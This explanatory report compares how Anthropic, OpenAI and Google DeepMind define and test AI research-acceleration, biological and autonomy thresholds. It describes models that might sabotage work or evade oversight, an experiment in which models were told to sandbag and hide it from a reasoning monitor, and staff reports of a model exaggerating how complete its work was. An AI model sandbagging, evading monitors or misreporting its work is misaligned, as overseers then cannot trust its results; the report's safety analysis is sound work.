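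The definitions that involve replacing whole teams also differ on cost. Anthropic counts a system as competitive if it costs no more than five times as much as the staff it would replace. If the researchers cost $1 billion a year and an AI system could do all their work for $4 billion, the system would meet Anthropic's test, but probably not Google DeepMind's. OpenAI sets no limit on cost.

Google DeepMind ranks automation above acceleration and recommends stronger security for it. It expects acceleration to come from models built into a company's way of working, so a thief who stole only the weights would gain less. Anthropic's 2025 policy made acceleration the higher threshold, but its automation threshold covered only an entry-level job. Anthropic now treats full automation and dramatic acceleration as two ways of reaching a single threshold. OpenAI likewise treats its two indicators for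 Critical as alternative ways of reaching that threshold.

When Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026, it dropped the entry-level researcher as a threshold. The main danger behind AI R&D-4 had been that AI systems might sabotage the company's work from within. The policy now in force covers this danger with a separate threshold for AI systems that people rely on heavily, that have extensive access to sensitive assets, and that have a moderate capacity for independent action and subterfuge. Because the definition includes access and reliance, a model can cross this threshold without becoming more capable if the company uses it more.

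Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's framework combines misalignment, previously a separate exploratory domain, with machine-learning research. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* (2026), a commentary by a member of the Centre for the Governance of AI, suggests that the company merged them because they have similar threat models and need similar safeguards. An automated researcher would be well placed to influence how its successors are built, so its reliability matters as much as its speed.

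The merged domain also has a lower level, the Stealth and Situational Awareness TCL, which requires no skill at AI research. A model reaches it when it understands its situation and can evade basic oversight well enough that Google DeepMind "cannot rule out the model significantly undermining human control". The company then periodically assesses the remaining risk, including from internal use. The same commentary calls this arguably the most important TCL to get right, but describes the definition as vague and says it is unclear which tests would show whether a model has reached it.

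### What doubled and fivefold progress mean

The speed-based definitions use different units, but converting them to calendar time allows a rough comparison. If the pace of progress doubles, progress that used to take a year takes six months.

OpenAI's Critical threshold requires a fivefold speedup over the 2024 pace of progress. As an example, OpenAI describes a generation of improvement, such as the step from o1 to o3, two of its early reasoning models, taking just four weeks. That would imply 20 weeks at the original pace. At the faster pace, a year of 2024 progress would take about ten and a half weeks.

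Speedups look much larger when expressed as growth in effective compute, because effective compute multiplies each year. Doubling the pace squares the yearly factor. If the ninefold increase in Anthropic's example were one year's growth, doubling the pace would make it about 81-fold, and a fivefold pace would make it nine to the fifth power, or about 59,000-fold.

| Pace of progress | Time for a year's baseline progress | Time for a 20-week generation | Growth in effective compute over a full year |
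|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 12 months | 20 weeks | 9 times |
| Doubled (Anthropic) | 6 months | 10 weeks | 81 times |
| Fivefold (OpenAI, Critical) | 2.4 months | 4 weeks | About 59,000 times |

The last figure assumes that the fivefold pace lasts a whole year, but OpenAI requires only "several months". Six months at that pace would bring two and a half years of baseline progress, or a 243-fold increase in effective compute.

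Anthropic's earlier AI R&D-5 threshold used a higher baseline. The company estimated that from 2018 to 2024, training compute grew 4.2-fold a year, better algorithms added a 2.8-fold gain, and improvements made after initial training added a 3-fold gain, for a combined increase of about 35-fold a year. Both the earlier threshold and the newer example are set at double the baseline pace, which means squaring the yearly increase. The square of 35 is 1,225, which Anthropic rounded to about 1,000. Without the improvements made after initial training, the baseline would be about 12-fold a year, close to the ninefold in the newer example. Much of the apparent drop from 1,000 to 81 therefore comes from what Anthropic counted in the baseline.

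The table omits Google DeepMind's acceleration level because "substantially" could mean almost any multiple. The company could decide that a 50% speedup is enough or wait for a tripling.

Even the numerical thresholds are not directly comparable, because they use different baselines. OpenAI's threshold is five times the 2024 pace, while Anthropic's is twice what the pace would be without significant help from AI. Suppose that more chips and staff alone have raised the pace to 1.5 times its 2024 level. AI would then have to double that 1.5-fold pace, to three times the 2024 level, to reach Anthropic's threshold, and multiply it by about 3.3 to reach OpenAI's. The two thresholds are still far apart, but closer than two and five.

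### Faster researchers and faster progress

Anthropic introduced its current kind of threshold in February 2026, describing AI that could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Readers pointed out that this could mean doubling either the rate at which AI capabilities improve or the productivity of researchers. In version 3.1, published in April, Anthropic clarified that it meant the rate of improvement in capabilities.

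The distinction between researcher productivity and the pace of AI progress matters because researchers are only one of the inputs to that progress. Suppose researchers spend four weeks of a ten-week project writing code and analyzing results, and six waiting for experiments to run. If an AI assistant makes them twice as productive, their part takes two weeks and the project takes eight, so it finishes only 1.25 times as fast. Even if their part took no time, the experiments would still take six weeks, and the speedup would be about 1.7 times.

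The effect on AI progress as a whole is smaller still. In Anthropic's ninefold example, half of the pace comes from a threefold increase in compute and half from a threefold gain in efficiency. If the company bought chips at the same rate as before and its methods improved 1.25 times as fast, effective compute would grow about 12-fold in a year. Overall progress would be only 12.5% faster, even with every researcher twice as productive.

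By the same numbers, if AI speeds up only the improvement of methods, methods would have to improve three times as fast to double the overall pace. Efficiency would then grow 27-fold in a year, which multiplied by the threefold increase in compute makes 81-fold growth. To reach OpenAI's fivefold pace in the same way, methods would have to improve nine times as fast. These figures would change if AI also helped the company obtain compute faster, for example by designing better chips.

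At Anthropic, output has risen faster than progress. In June 2026, Fortune (2026) reported on a post in which Marina Favaro and Jack Clark said that the company's AI model Claude was writing more than 80% of the code added to its codebase, and that engineers were shipping about eight times as much code per quarter as they had before 2025. But according to SiliconANGLE, Anthropic judged in its August Risk Report that the pace of progress had not yet doubled, though it was less confident of this than before. The eightfold rise does not show that engineers were eight times as productive, since some of the code may be unnecessary or of little value. A threshold based on output could therefore be crossed long before one based on progress.

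OpenAI's High tier is closer to a measure of productivity. It is based on how much the model helps researchers, and doesn't require AI to advance any faster. A company could therefore reach High well before it reaches either Anthropic's threshold or OpenAI's Critical tier.

### When AI only keeps progress steady

Anthropic revised the threshold again in July 2026 because, if other sources of progress weakened, progress could be twice as fast as it would be without AI but no faster than before.

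Suppose the fastest sustained pace before AI contributed much was ten points a year on some index of capabilities. Other sources of progress then weaken, so the pace without AI would fall to five points, but AI tools bring it back to ten. Under the April wording, in Anthropic's version 3.1, this could count as a doubling, because ten is twice the five points expected without AI. The July wording also requires a pace double the fastest that Anthropic has observed over at least three model generations without significant AI contributions. In this example, that would be 20 points a year.

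Anthropic argues that a constant or slowing pace is a good reason to expect the trend to continue, as long as other factors keep offsetting AI's contribution. The July version also tightened what a doubling must imply. Even greater acceleration must now seem likely, whereas in April it was enough that the trend "could lead to" it.

The revised threshold better suits Anthropic's aim of detecting the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems at an increasing rate. But it could hide how much the company relies on AI. In the example, half of all progress already depends on AI tools. If other sources of progress recovered to ten points a year and AI still doubled the pace, progress would rise to 20 points a year even if the AI had not improved.

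### Early warning or late confirmation

Doubling the pace of AI progress would not be catastrophic in itself. After a year, AI would be one year further ahead than people had expected. The greater concern is that the acceleration would continue, which is why Anthropic's definition refers to "even greater acceleration" and the company describes the threshold as marking an onset.

Suppose the pace of progress has doubled, and that it doubles again with each additional year's worth of progress. The first year's worth would take six months, the second three months, and the third about six weeks, so three years of progress would arrive in less than eleven months. A company that acted at the first doubling would have most of that time left, while one that waited for an eightfold speedup would have very little. Progress might not continue this way, because experiments still take time and chips are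 limited, but a developer could not be sure of that at the first doubling.

Developers tend to recognize a threshold late when it is defined by an outcome. To confirm that the pace of AI progress has doubled, a developer has to measure it for long enough to rule out that one unusually good model explains the change. Suppose model generations normally take 20 weeks, and the developer waits for two to arrive in ten weeks each. In those 20 weeks, AI would advance as much as it previously did in 40. The developer must also estimate how fast progress would have been without AI, which nobody can observe directly.

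OpenAI's fivefold threshold is more exposed to this problem. *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, a critique published online, argues that about three years of progress could accumulate before the company recognized that it had crossed the line. That estimate assumes that "several months" means about seven, the time needed to make three years of progress at five times the baseline pace. If three months were enough, 15 months' worth would accumulate. The critique also objects that OpenAI doesn't specify the period or explain how to compare one generation's improvement with another's. Late recognition would delay OpenAI's stated response to a Critical model, which is to halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards.

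OpenAI treats either of two indicators as enough for a Critical rating. The leading indicator is a superhuman research-scientist agent, which testers might identify before it has sped up progress. The lagging indicator is the fivefold speedup, which appears only after the change has happened. The leading indicator could give a false alarm if a shortage of computing time kept such an agent from speeding up research. It could also miss an acceleration produced by thousands of less capable agents, in which case OpenAI would have to rely on the lagging indicator.

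Anthropic's definition counts an expected doubling of the pace as well as an observed one, so the company can act earlier. How much this helps depends on the forecast, and the definition doesn't specify what evidence would show that the pace is about to double.

In its review of the AI research section of Anthropic's February Risk Report, METR (2026) objected that Anthropic's argument overlooked the possibility that AI could substantially accelerate research before fully automating it. It recommended that the company report evidence that could serve as "more leading indicators of AI progress". Full automation is a late sign of acceleration because some parts of a researcher's job may remain unautomated long after AI has made everything else much faster.

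The online critique of OpenAI proposes a halt when an independent body judges that a model's 50% time horizon has passed two months. This horizon is the length of tasks, in skilled human working time, that the model completes 50% of the time. Testers could measure it before AI progress sped up. However, it would bring back the older idea of autonomy as the ability to do long tasks, and it wouldn't show how much that ability would speed up a company's research.

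Google DeepMind defines acceleration level 1 by acceleration that has already happened, but it also sets "alert thresholds" below its CCLs. These are meant to warn the company if a model might reach a CCL before the next full assessment. They can draw on test results and expert judgment, so the company can start responding before the acceleration happens.

Anthropic acknowledges that its threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize" and that it may make sense to add earlier or more easily measured thresholds with less demanding safeguards. OpenAI already has an earlier threshold, High, which comes before Critical. OpenAI says it needs to have made significant progress on the safety research, operations and security that Critical would require by the time a model reaches High. However, its framework specifically requires only security controls for self-improvement at High.

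## Tests for whether a model has reached a biological tier

Developers cannot test a biological threshold directly, because that would mean asking people to build a weapon. They use substitutes, some of which resemble that task much more closely than others. Question sets resemble it least. Written plans, expert ratings and controlled trials on paper come closer, and laboratory trials in which novices work with harmless materials come closest. Closer tests generally cost more and take longer, so developers have many test scores and very few laboratory results.

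### Question sets

SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety published the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) in 2025. Its 322 questions test practical laboratory knowledge, especially how to work out why an experiment has failed. Each question comes with several statements, and a person or model gets credit only for picking every true statement and no false ones.

Even specialists score poorly under this strict marking. *AIs Are Expert-Level at Many Virology Skills* reports that expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions in their own areas of expertise. Someone who judges each of five statements correctly 75% of the time will get the whole question right only about 24% of the time, and would need to judge about 90% of statements correctly to score 58%.

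OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8% in 2025 and outscored 94% of the experts on the questions each expert had answered. Later scores come from Anthropic's system cards, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), and SecureBio's tests, including those in its *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*.

| Who took the test | Score | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Expert virologists | 22.1% | SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety |
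| o3 | 43.8% | SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety |
| GPT-5.5 | 52.0% | SecureBio |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | About 54% | SecureBio |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 57% | Anthropic |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 56% | Anthropic |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 58% | Anthropic |
| GPT-6 Astra | 55.8% | OpenAI |
| GPT-6 Astra, pre-release version | 57.8% | SecureBio, in OpenAI's system card |

Anthropic considers a score notable if it reaches the experts' average of 22.1%. OpenAI's threshold is 31%, its estimate of an 80th-percentile expert's score. o3 passed both thresholds in 2025, so passing them now does little to distinguish a new model from an old one.

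OpenAI uses the VCT as one of four tests for its High tier. GPT-6 Astra passed three of the four after OpenAI adjusted for questions the model refused to answer. It failed the fourth, which covers troubleshooting well-known published procedures, scoring 41.4% against a threshold of 54%. OpenAI suspects that two of the tests Astra passed are saturated or close to it, and may retire them.

To test for the Critical tier, OpenAI asks models to predict the results of mostly unpublished laboratory experiments, because it thinks that designing something new is a major obstacle to novel weapons. Astra missed the thresholds on all four current tests. Its best scores on three of them were 0.53 against a threshold of 0.60, 0.40 against 0.60, and 0.45 against 0.75. OpenAI set these thresholds provisionally, drawing on a survey of 14 outside experts for the three newest tests.

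Anthropic uses a similar exercise for CB-2, in which models analyze unfamiliar biological data and propose new designs. Dyno Therapeutics, which developed the exercise, had already given it to 57 people from the top of the US job market in this field. Mythos 5.1 outperformed the 90th-percentile human at prediction. Anthropic considers such a result necessary but not sufficient for CB-2, because the exercise lasts about two hours and covers only one part of a long project.

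*Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment, argues that even this result may understate the model's ability. It estimates that the human participants had two to ten times more resources than the model, measured by cost. The reviewers want Anthropic to raise the model's computing budget or show how its score changes with more computing.

SecureBio's evaluation of GPT-6 Astra before its release gave mixed results. Astra set a new high on the VCT but scored 61.6% on a test of very rare expert knowledge, below GPT-5.6 Sol's 67.6%. It did better on longer tasks that required it to use software, and a developer relying only on question sets would have missed much of that gain. When SecureBio asked the models to rebuild published biological AI tools from the papers describing them, a version of Astra without safeguards recovered 83% of the tools' original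 performance, compared with 69% for Sol on the same six tasks.

Scores can also be too low because a model deliberately underperforms. OpenAI instructed Astra and Sol to do badly on a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge, and their accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When OpenAI also told Astra to hide that it was underperforming, a monitor that read its written reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the questions Astra had missed on purpose. The models were following instructions, so this doesn't show that they underperform without being told to. But OpenAI concluded that it probably couldn't reliably catch a model that did.

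Even a genuine high score shows only that the model has the knowledge, not whether a novice would know what to ask, notice a wrong answer or manage the hands-on work.

### Written plans

Longer exercises require a model, or people using one, to plan a whole project. Anthropic has two such automated exercises for CB-1 and considers a score above 0.80 notable. Mythos 5 scored 0.77 and 0.91, and Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 and 0.87.

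Mythos 5 scored 0.77, lower than Mythos Preview, but Anthropic did not think this reflected a real loss of ability. Mythos 5 wrote shorter answers and skipped small steps that the marking scheme rewarded. This kind of exercise measures how closely a plan matches what the graders expected, so a terse plan can lose marks without being worse.

Anthropic also ran a planning exercise on a defensive problem in agriculture. Six biologists with doctorates each worked with a partner skilled in using AI models, and each pair had 16 hours to develop a strategy with Mythos 5. Three of the pairs included a specialist in the subject, and three included a general microbiologist. Two of the three generalist pairs beat all three specialist pairs on both scientific quality and feasibility.

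The graders estimated that the work would have taken 72.5 working days on average without AI. If they meant one person's working days, each pair used four such days, about one-eighteenth of the estimate. Anthropic called the exercise its strongest single piece of evidence that Mythos 5 might have reached CB-2.

When Anthropic repeated the exercise with Mythos 5.1, using two specialist pairs and three generalist pairs, the specialists did slightly better. The graders still couldn't reliably tell the two groups' submissions apart, and the best generalist pair outscored one specialist pair on every measure. With only five or six pairs per exercise, one unusually able participant could explain why the order changed.

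Neither exercise had a group working without AI, so the graders had to guess how much time it saved. Nobody carried out the plans either, so a plan that impressed the graders might still fail in the laboratory. Anthropic acknowledges that it can't test in practice the biological designs its models produce in these evaluations.

### Expert red teaming

In red teaming, specialists spend hours trying to get dangerous help from a model and then judge how useful that help was. Anthropic's reviewers rate uplift from 0, for nothing beyond textbooks and simple searches, to 4, for rare insights that few experts could provide. A 2 means the model saves an expert meaningful time, and a 3 means using it is like consulting a knowledgeable specialist.

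The biology experts gave Mythos 5.1 a median score of 2. Those who had also tested Mythos 5 rated Mythos 5.1 the same or lower. Two of the three chemistry experts found Mythos 5.1 comparable to a knowledgeable expert, while the third gave it a 0. No expert has yet given any Claude model a 4.

Anthropic's decisions about CB-2 depend heavily on these ratings because its models already do well on the automated tests. The company bases its judgment that Mythos 5.1 falls short largely on the observations of people who worked with it. They found that it rarely produced new ideas, presented overly optimistic plans, and sometimes misreported what published papers had found. The outside review agrees that Mythos 5.1 is probably below CB-2, but objects that the decision depends on subjective judgments from possibly fewer than ten experts and that Anthropic disclosed no independent check of its biological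 assessment.

Most of the red teaming used an earlier version of Mythos 5.1 without safeguards. Anthropic suspects that this version had somewhat worse judgment than the released model, and is therefore slightly less confident in the result. If Anthropic is right, the experts may have underrated the released model.

SecureBio also relies on a few specialists. Three of them, with a combined 36 years of laboratory experience, spent about 22 hours with two early versions of GPT-5.5. Its scientific reasoning impressed them, but its refusals made it hard to find the limits of its knowledge. SecureBio's experts later found that GPT-5.6 Sol meaningfully helped even experts, but people still had to guide it because its judgment was limited.

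Red teaming can reveal weaknesses that a question set misses, such as a model's tendency to agree with a bad plan. It is a poor guide to how much a model would help novices, because the experts who do the red teaming ask better questions. In Anthropic's tests, users who knew how to challenge the model were more likely to catch its errors, while others carried them forward.

### Uplift trials on paper

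An uplift trial compares people who have the model with people who don't. For Mythos 5, Anthropic had seven chemists with doctorates do a written task using the model and three others do it using only the internet. It reports that the model gave significant uplift. A trial this small can reveal a very large effect, but it can't measure its size with any precision.

In a related biological exercise, five teams each had a biologist, an operations specialist and an experienced user of AI models. The teams reported moderate to high uplift on most parts of the task, but every plan had critical gaps. Anthropic describes no comparison teams without the model, so this uplift is the participants' own estimate.

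*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang et al., 2026) reports a larger study of novices, who worked on eight sets of computer-based problems relevant to biosecurity, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with AI models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Experts with only the internet had also been scored on four of the sets, and the novices with AI beat them on three.

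The models working alone often did better than the novices using them, so inexperienced users do not get the full benefit of what a model can do. A developer that measures uplift by the model's own score will therefore overstate what novices gain today. This gap could shrink as people get better at using AI.

These trials measure a difference between people, which is what the definitions of CB-1 and High describe. But they end with a written answer, so they leave out the physical work.

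### A laboratory trial with novices

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman, Mathiowetz and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 novices to use either AI models or only the internet while attempting a series of laboratory tasks that stood in for more dangerous work. They registered their plan in advance, and independent judges assessed the results. Earlier public studies of hands-on work were rare, and were either very short or had ten or fewer participants.

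The models made no clear difference to the main outcome. In the AI group, 5.2% of participants completed the core series of tasks, compared with 6.6% in the internet group. That is about four people compared with five, so the trial could easily have missed a doubling of the success rate.

A later analysis that pooled the individual tasks estimated that a novice with AI was about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task as one without it, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The data are therefore compatible with AI reducing the chance of success, not changing it, or more than doubling it. The group with AI had higher success rates on four of the five tasks, but none of the differences was statistically significant.

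An uplift of 1.4 on one task could be more serious if it recurred at each step of a project. If a project has three steps and the model multiplies the chance of success at each by 1.4, independently of the others, the chance of completing all three rises by a factor of about 2.7. The trial found no such increase, but it had too few completions to rule one out.

### The dispute over tacit knowledge

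Skeptics of biological risk from AI often argue that written tests overstate the danger because making a weapon takes tacit knowledge, the hands-on skill that text can't convey.

The laboratory trial supports the first premise. More than nine in ten participants in both groups failed to complete the core tasks, even with access to a laboratory. But they had limited time and no strong motive, and a determined person could practice for longer.

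Brent and McKelvey mainly dispute the second premise. They argue that much of what makes a technical project succeed can be put into words, and they identify the elements that a language model can describe. They also asked three models from 2024, Llama 3.1 405B, ChatGPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, about a hazardous laboratory procedure. They judge the models' guidance accurate and conclude that such models could already help a motivated user develop a biological weapon.

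Some of OpenAI's results fit their view. One of its tests uses unpublished procedures that scientists wrote from their own laboratory experience, with errors that people normally learn to recognize through practice. GPT-6 Astra scored 48.4% on this test, above the 36.4% threshold, but it missed the threshold on the test of well-known published procedures. A model that lacked practical knowledge should have done relatively worse on the unpublished procedures. The laboratory trial also weakens the strongest form of the premise, since a few novices completed the core tasks using only the internet.

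However, Brent and McKelvey's conversations with the models show that the models could put a good deal of practical advice into words, but not that a novice could succeed by following it. Brent and McKelvey judged the advice as knowledgeable readers, who may unconsciously fill in gaps that a beginner might not notice.

Written tests seem to have overstated how much models from around 2025 helped novices in the laboratory. Zhang and colleagues measured an uplift of about four on computer-based problems, while Hong and colleagues estimated about 1.4 for a typical laboratory task, and the two intervals don't overlap. The studies used different tasks and measures, so the ratio between these figures can't be used to convert one kind of uplift into the other. But the difference is a good reason not to assume that a high test score means an equally large gain in the laboratory.

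The laboratory trial doesn't settle how much today's models help. It used models from mid-2025. The best VCT score in the table above was 43.8% then and is about 58% now. Hong and colleagues also warn that the trial may understate the benefit to more proficient novices, which matters because neither CB-1 nor High is about complete beginners. Developers would learn more from repeating the trial with current models and science graduates than from another question set.

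The dispute matters less for CB-2 and Critical. A well-resourced team can hire people with practical skill, so it may instead lack original ideas or scientific judgment. Written exercises and red teaming test these more directly, although they can't show whether the resulting designs would work.

### Findings for current models

Developers have placed the models below in their lower biological tier, not the upper one. GPT-6.2 Astra's rating comes from the November launch.

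| Model | Date, 2026 | Lower tier | Upper tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | June | Treated as CB-1 | Below CB-2, but near the border |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | September | Treated as CB-1 | Below CB-2, with some uncertainty |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | Treated as High | Below Critical |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | High | Not rated Critical |

The table doesn't include Anthropic's newer Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, or Google's Gemini 4.

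The lower-tier findings are partly precautionary. Anthropic says it is hard to be fully confident that a model passes CB-1, and that it would classify Mythos 5 at CB-1 unless it had compelling evidence to the contrary. OpenAI says further laboratory studies might change its conclusion about GPT-6 Astra.

Anthropic rated both Claude Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1 below CB-2, but it was more worried about Mythos 5 than that rating suggests. It thought Mythos 5 could probably speed up novel weapons work by expert teams with ample resources and materially improve their chances of success. It also thought the model might now be able to replace world-class experts in a few areas. It kept Mythos 5 below CB-2 because the model was weak at open-ended ideas and at recovering from serious errors. Anthropic found only modest gains in Mythos 5.1 and no significant improvement in these weaknesses, so it kept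 the same rating.

### Why developers' results are hard to compare

Developers often use tests with similar names, but a pass at one company may not be a pass at another. *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act*, published by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) in October 2026, found that methods, baselines and reporting formats differ between companies, which makes it harder for regulators to tell whether a developer has assessed a model's risks adequately.

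Dyno Therapeutics developed versions of the same test for Anthropic and OpenAI. In both, the model predicts how well variants of a protein shell will assemble. Anthropic considers a result notable if the model beats a freely available protein-prediction tool without using that tool or any training examples. OpenAI supplies 5,000 labeled examples and requires a score of 0.600, about twice the 0.288 achieved by a simple method based on the same tool. Mythos 5.1 passed Anthropic's test, while GPT-6 Astra failed OpenAI's with 0.528. This doesn't show that Mythos 5.1 is the better model, because Astra also comfortably beat the simple method.

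OpenAI and SecureBio also score refusals differently. OpenAI counts a refused question as a success, to get a cautious upper estimate of what the model knows, while SecureBio leaves refused questions out. Astra's published scores on one of OpenAI's tests, a 60-question test of practical laboratory knowledge, imply that it answered 38 questions correctly and refused 16.

| How refusals count | Astra's score |
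|---|---|
| As wrong answers | 63.3% |
| Left out | 86.4% |
| As correct answers | 90.0% |

The threshold is 80%, so the same set of answers can fall well below it or well above it.

Two scores from the same evaluator may not be comparable, because the tasks or the version of the test can differ. In SecureBio's July summary, GPT-5.6 Sol recovered 82% of the published performance when it rebuilt biological AI tools, close to GPT-6 Astra's 83%. On the six tasks that both models attempted, Sol recovered only 69%, so the overall figures understate the progress between the two models. Anthropic updated its version of the VCT between Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1. On the newer version, Mythos 5 scores 59%, one point higher than Mythos 5.1. The first table shows Mythos 5.1 two points ahead because it gives Mythos 5's score on the older version.

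Some companies have published too little to compare. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) found that Anthropic had reported more than ten biological and chemical evaluations for Claude Opus 4, in considerable detail, while DeepSeek had reported none for R1. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) groups biological risks with chemical, radiological and nuclear ones, as the company's threshold does, so a comparison of biology alone would require separate results.

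GovAI also found that evaluators have focused on the standard public version of a model and have tested versions for vetted users less consistently. Those users may have fewer restrictions on biological work, as they do with Mythos 5.1. An accurate evaluation of the public version could therefore miss the version that provides the most help.

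## Tests for whether a model has reached an autonomy tier

Anthropic's AI research threshold has two parts, one about replacing research staff and one about doubling the pace of progress. Testers can study the first by giving a model research work and comparing its results with a skilled person's. The second describes a whole company over many months, so the evidence for it comes from trends and internal records. OpenAI's High tier requires a third kind of evidence, which is how much a model helps the researchers who use it.

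### The time horizon

METR introduced the time horizon in March 2025. To measure it, METR establishes how long each of a set of software tasks takes a skilled person, from a few seconds to many hours. It then has a model attempt each task several times and records how often it succeeds. Models generally succeed less often on tasks that take people longer, and METR fits a curve to the decline. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which that curve falls to a 50% success rate. For Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, it is 11 hours 59 minutes.

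METR also gives the length at which the model succeeds 80% of the time, which for Opus 4.6 is only 1 hour 10 minutes. Those two points are enough to reconstruct the curve:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = k × log₂(H / t)

Here p is the chance of success, t is the time the task takes a human, H is the 50% horizon, and k is how steeply p falls as t increases. For Opus 4.6, k is about 0.41, so each doubling of task length cuts the odds of success by about a third.

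| Human working time | Chance that Opus 4.6 succeeds |
|---|---|
| 18 minutes | 90% |
| 1 hour 10 minutes | 80% |
| 12 hours | 50% |
| 24 hours | 40% |
| 80 hours (two working weeks) | 24% |

A company that needed nine successes in ten could rely on Opus 4.6 only for tasks of up to about 18 minutes, despite its 12-hour horizon. The last two rows are less certain because they depend on extending the curve beyond most of METR's tasks.

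Estimates of a model's time horizon are also uncertain. METR first estimated Opus 4.6's horizon at about 14.5 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 6 to 98 hours, and later revised the point estimate to just under 12 hours. The interval was wide because the test suite had few tasks hard enough for the model to fail, so a handful of results largely determined where the model's success curve crossed 50%.

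The limits of newer models' abilities are harder to measure. In June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not estimate an upper limit for the model's abilities. Mythos 5 solved some tasks that no public model had solved in METR's earlier evaluations. METR said it would need more hard tasks to find a limit by testing alone.

Even an accurate time horizon would not show that a model could replace a researcher. METR's tasks come with a definition of success, whereas much of a researcher's job is deciding what to try and how to tell whether it worked. On a more open-ended research task, Mythos 5 made poor choices about which measures of success and which information to prioritize. METR concluded that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier projects lasting several weeks.

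METR relied less on its own tests when it assessed Mythos 5.1. Anthropic gave METR scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with a member of staff, and METR (2026) ran three tests of its own over ten business days. In one, a contrived contest to train a small language model quickly, Mythos 5.1 did markedly better than Anthropic's earlier public models, but METR thought it plausible that Anthropic had trained the models on similar tasks. The other two, an open-ended research report and an exercise in evaluating conceptual arguments, required more judgment, and Mythos 5.1 fell short of experts on both.

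METR suspects that AI research depends more on such judgment than most tests do, because experiments are expensive and feedback is scarce. It therefore reached the same conclusion about Mythos 5.1 on multi-week projects as it had for Mythos 5, but expected Mythos 5.1 to speed up researchers noticeably. For Mythos 5.2, METR (2026) found a substantial improvement on tasks with checkable answers and again thought full automation unlikely, though it was uncertain.

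### Replaying past problems

Anthropic has largely stopped using its older automated research tests to decide whether a model has reached the threshold, because recent models have exceeded the best human scores on many of them. Its newer test, CoBench, uses problems that arose in the company's own work. The model receives Anthropic's code, logs, internal messages and documents as they stood on a past date, and has to find the root cause of a problem that engineers later solved. Another model grades the answer against the cause the engineers identified.

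Mowshowitz gives three scores from the August 2026 Risk Report. Anthropic uses Model 2 internally and does not plan to release it.

| Model | CoBench score |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 50.3% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 54.8% |
| Model 2 | 62.8% |
| Minimum Anthropic expects of a full substitute for its research staff | 85% |

To reach 85%, Model 2 would have to eliminate about 60% of its failures. This gap is evidence against full replacement. A score above 85% would be weaker evidence for full replacement, because finding the cause of a known problem is only part of research, and Anthropic says that a true substitute might score much higher than 85%.

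Small differences in CoBench scores may not reflect differences in usefulness. On a slightly larger set of problems, Mythos 5.1 scored a little below Claude Opus 5, although Anthropic's staff found Mythos 5.1 somewhat more useful for this kind of work. Anthropic suggests that it may have scored lower because it ran shorter investigations.

CoBench also provides little evidence about the second part of the threshold. A model that solves half of such problems could save engineers a lot of time if they can quickly recognize its wrong answers, but it might save very little if checking an answer takes as long as finding the cause.

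### What staff see at work

Anthropic gives the most weight to its staff's experience using a model in their own research. Staff found that Mythos 5.1 often presented guesses it could easily have checked as facts, exaggerated how complete its work was, left important claims unverified or ignored key instructions. It sometimes kept repeating an action that wasn't working or destroyed its own work. Anthropic considered these weaknesses milder than those of some earlier models, but still judged that Mythos 5.1 was not close to replacing its researchers, especially senior ones.

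The system card for an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.8, describes five such failures individually. Anthropic labels three as ignored correction and two as fabrication, and some have more than one label. Such failures are good evidence that a model cannot yet work unsupervised, but weaker evidence about acceleration, because a supervised model can make frequent mistakes and still save time.

Surveys can cover more people's experience, but their answers depend heavily on the questions. Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff to conclude that Opus 4.6 could not automate research. The most important question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. Five people initially answered something other than "unlikely". Anthropic followed up with them and reported that they had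 been thinking of a different threshold or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. It then reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold.

METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the evidence did not adequately support Anthropic's conclusion that the risk was very low. METR's main objection to the survey was that the lowest available answer covered every probability below 50%. If all 16 people surveyed had thought there was a 40% chance that the model could replace a researcher, they could all have answered "unlikely". METR suggested adding an option for less than 1%, or letting people enter any percentage.

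METR also objected to how Anthropic conducted the survey. Staff could see from the survey's title and introduction that Anthropic would use it to decide whether the model had reached a higher safety level, and a heading referred to abilities "we don't expect to see". Anthropic followed up only with people whose answers implied more risk, which could have biased the results toward showing less risk. METR saw summaries of those conversations and had no reason to think that Anthropic had strongly pressured anyone.

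METR was skeptical that people can judge how much AI helps them, partly because of its own experience with randomized trials. In one, published in 2025, experienced software developers believed AI had made them about 20% faster when it had slowed them by 19%. That trial used early-2025 tools, so it is weak evidence of how useful current models are, but it shows that people can misjudge the direction of the effect as well as its size.

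METR wrote two versions of the review. In the original, METR raised a significant issue with how Anthropic presented its evidence, because Anthropic had counted one of the five people as a "no" although that person had never directly answered the question. The updated version omits this issue because METR expected Anthropic to correct its report, and it also omits one minor issue. METR recommends the original to readers because it describes the report as METR received it.

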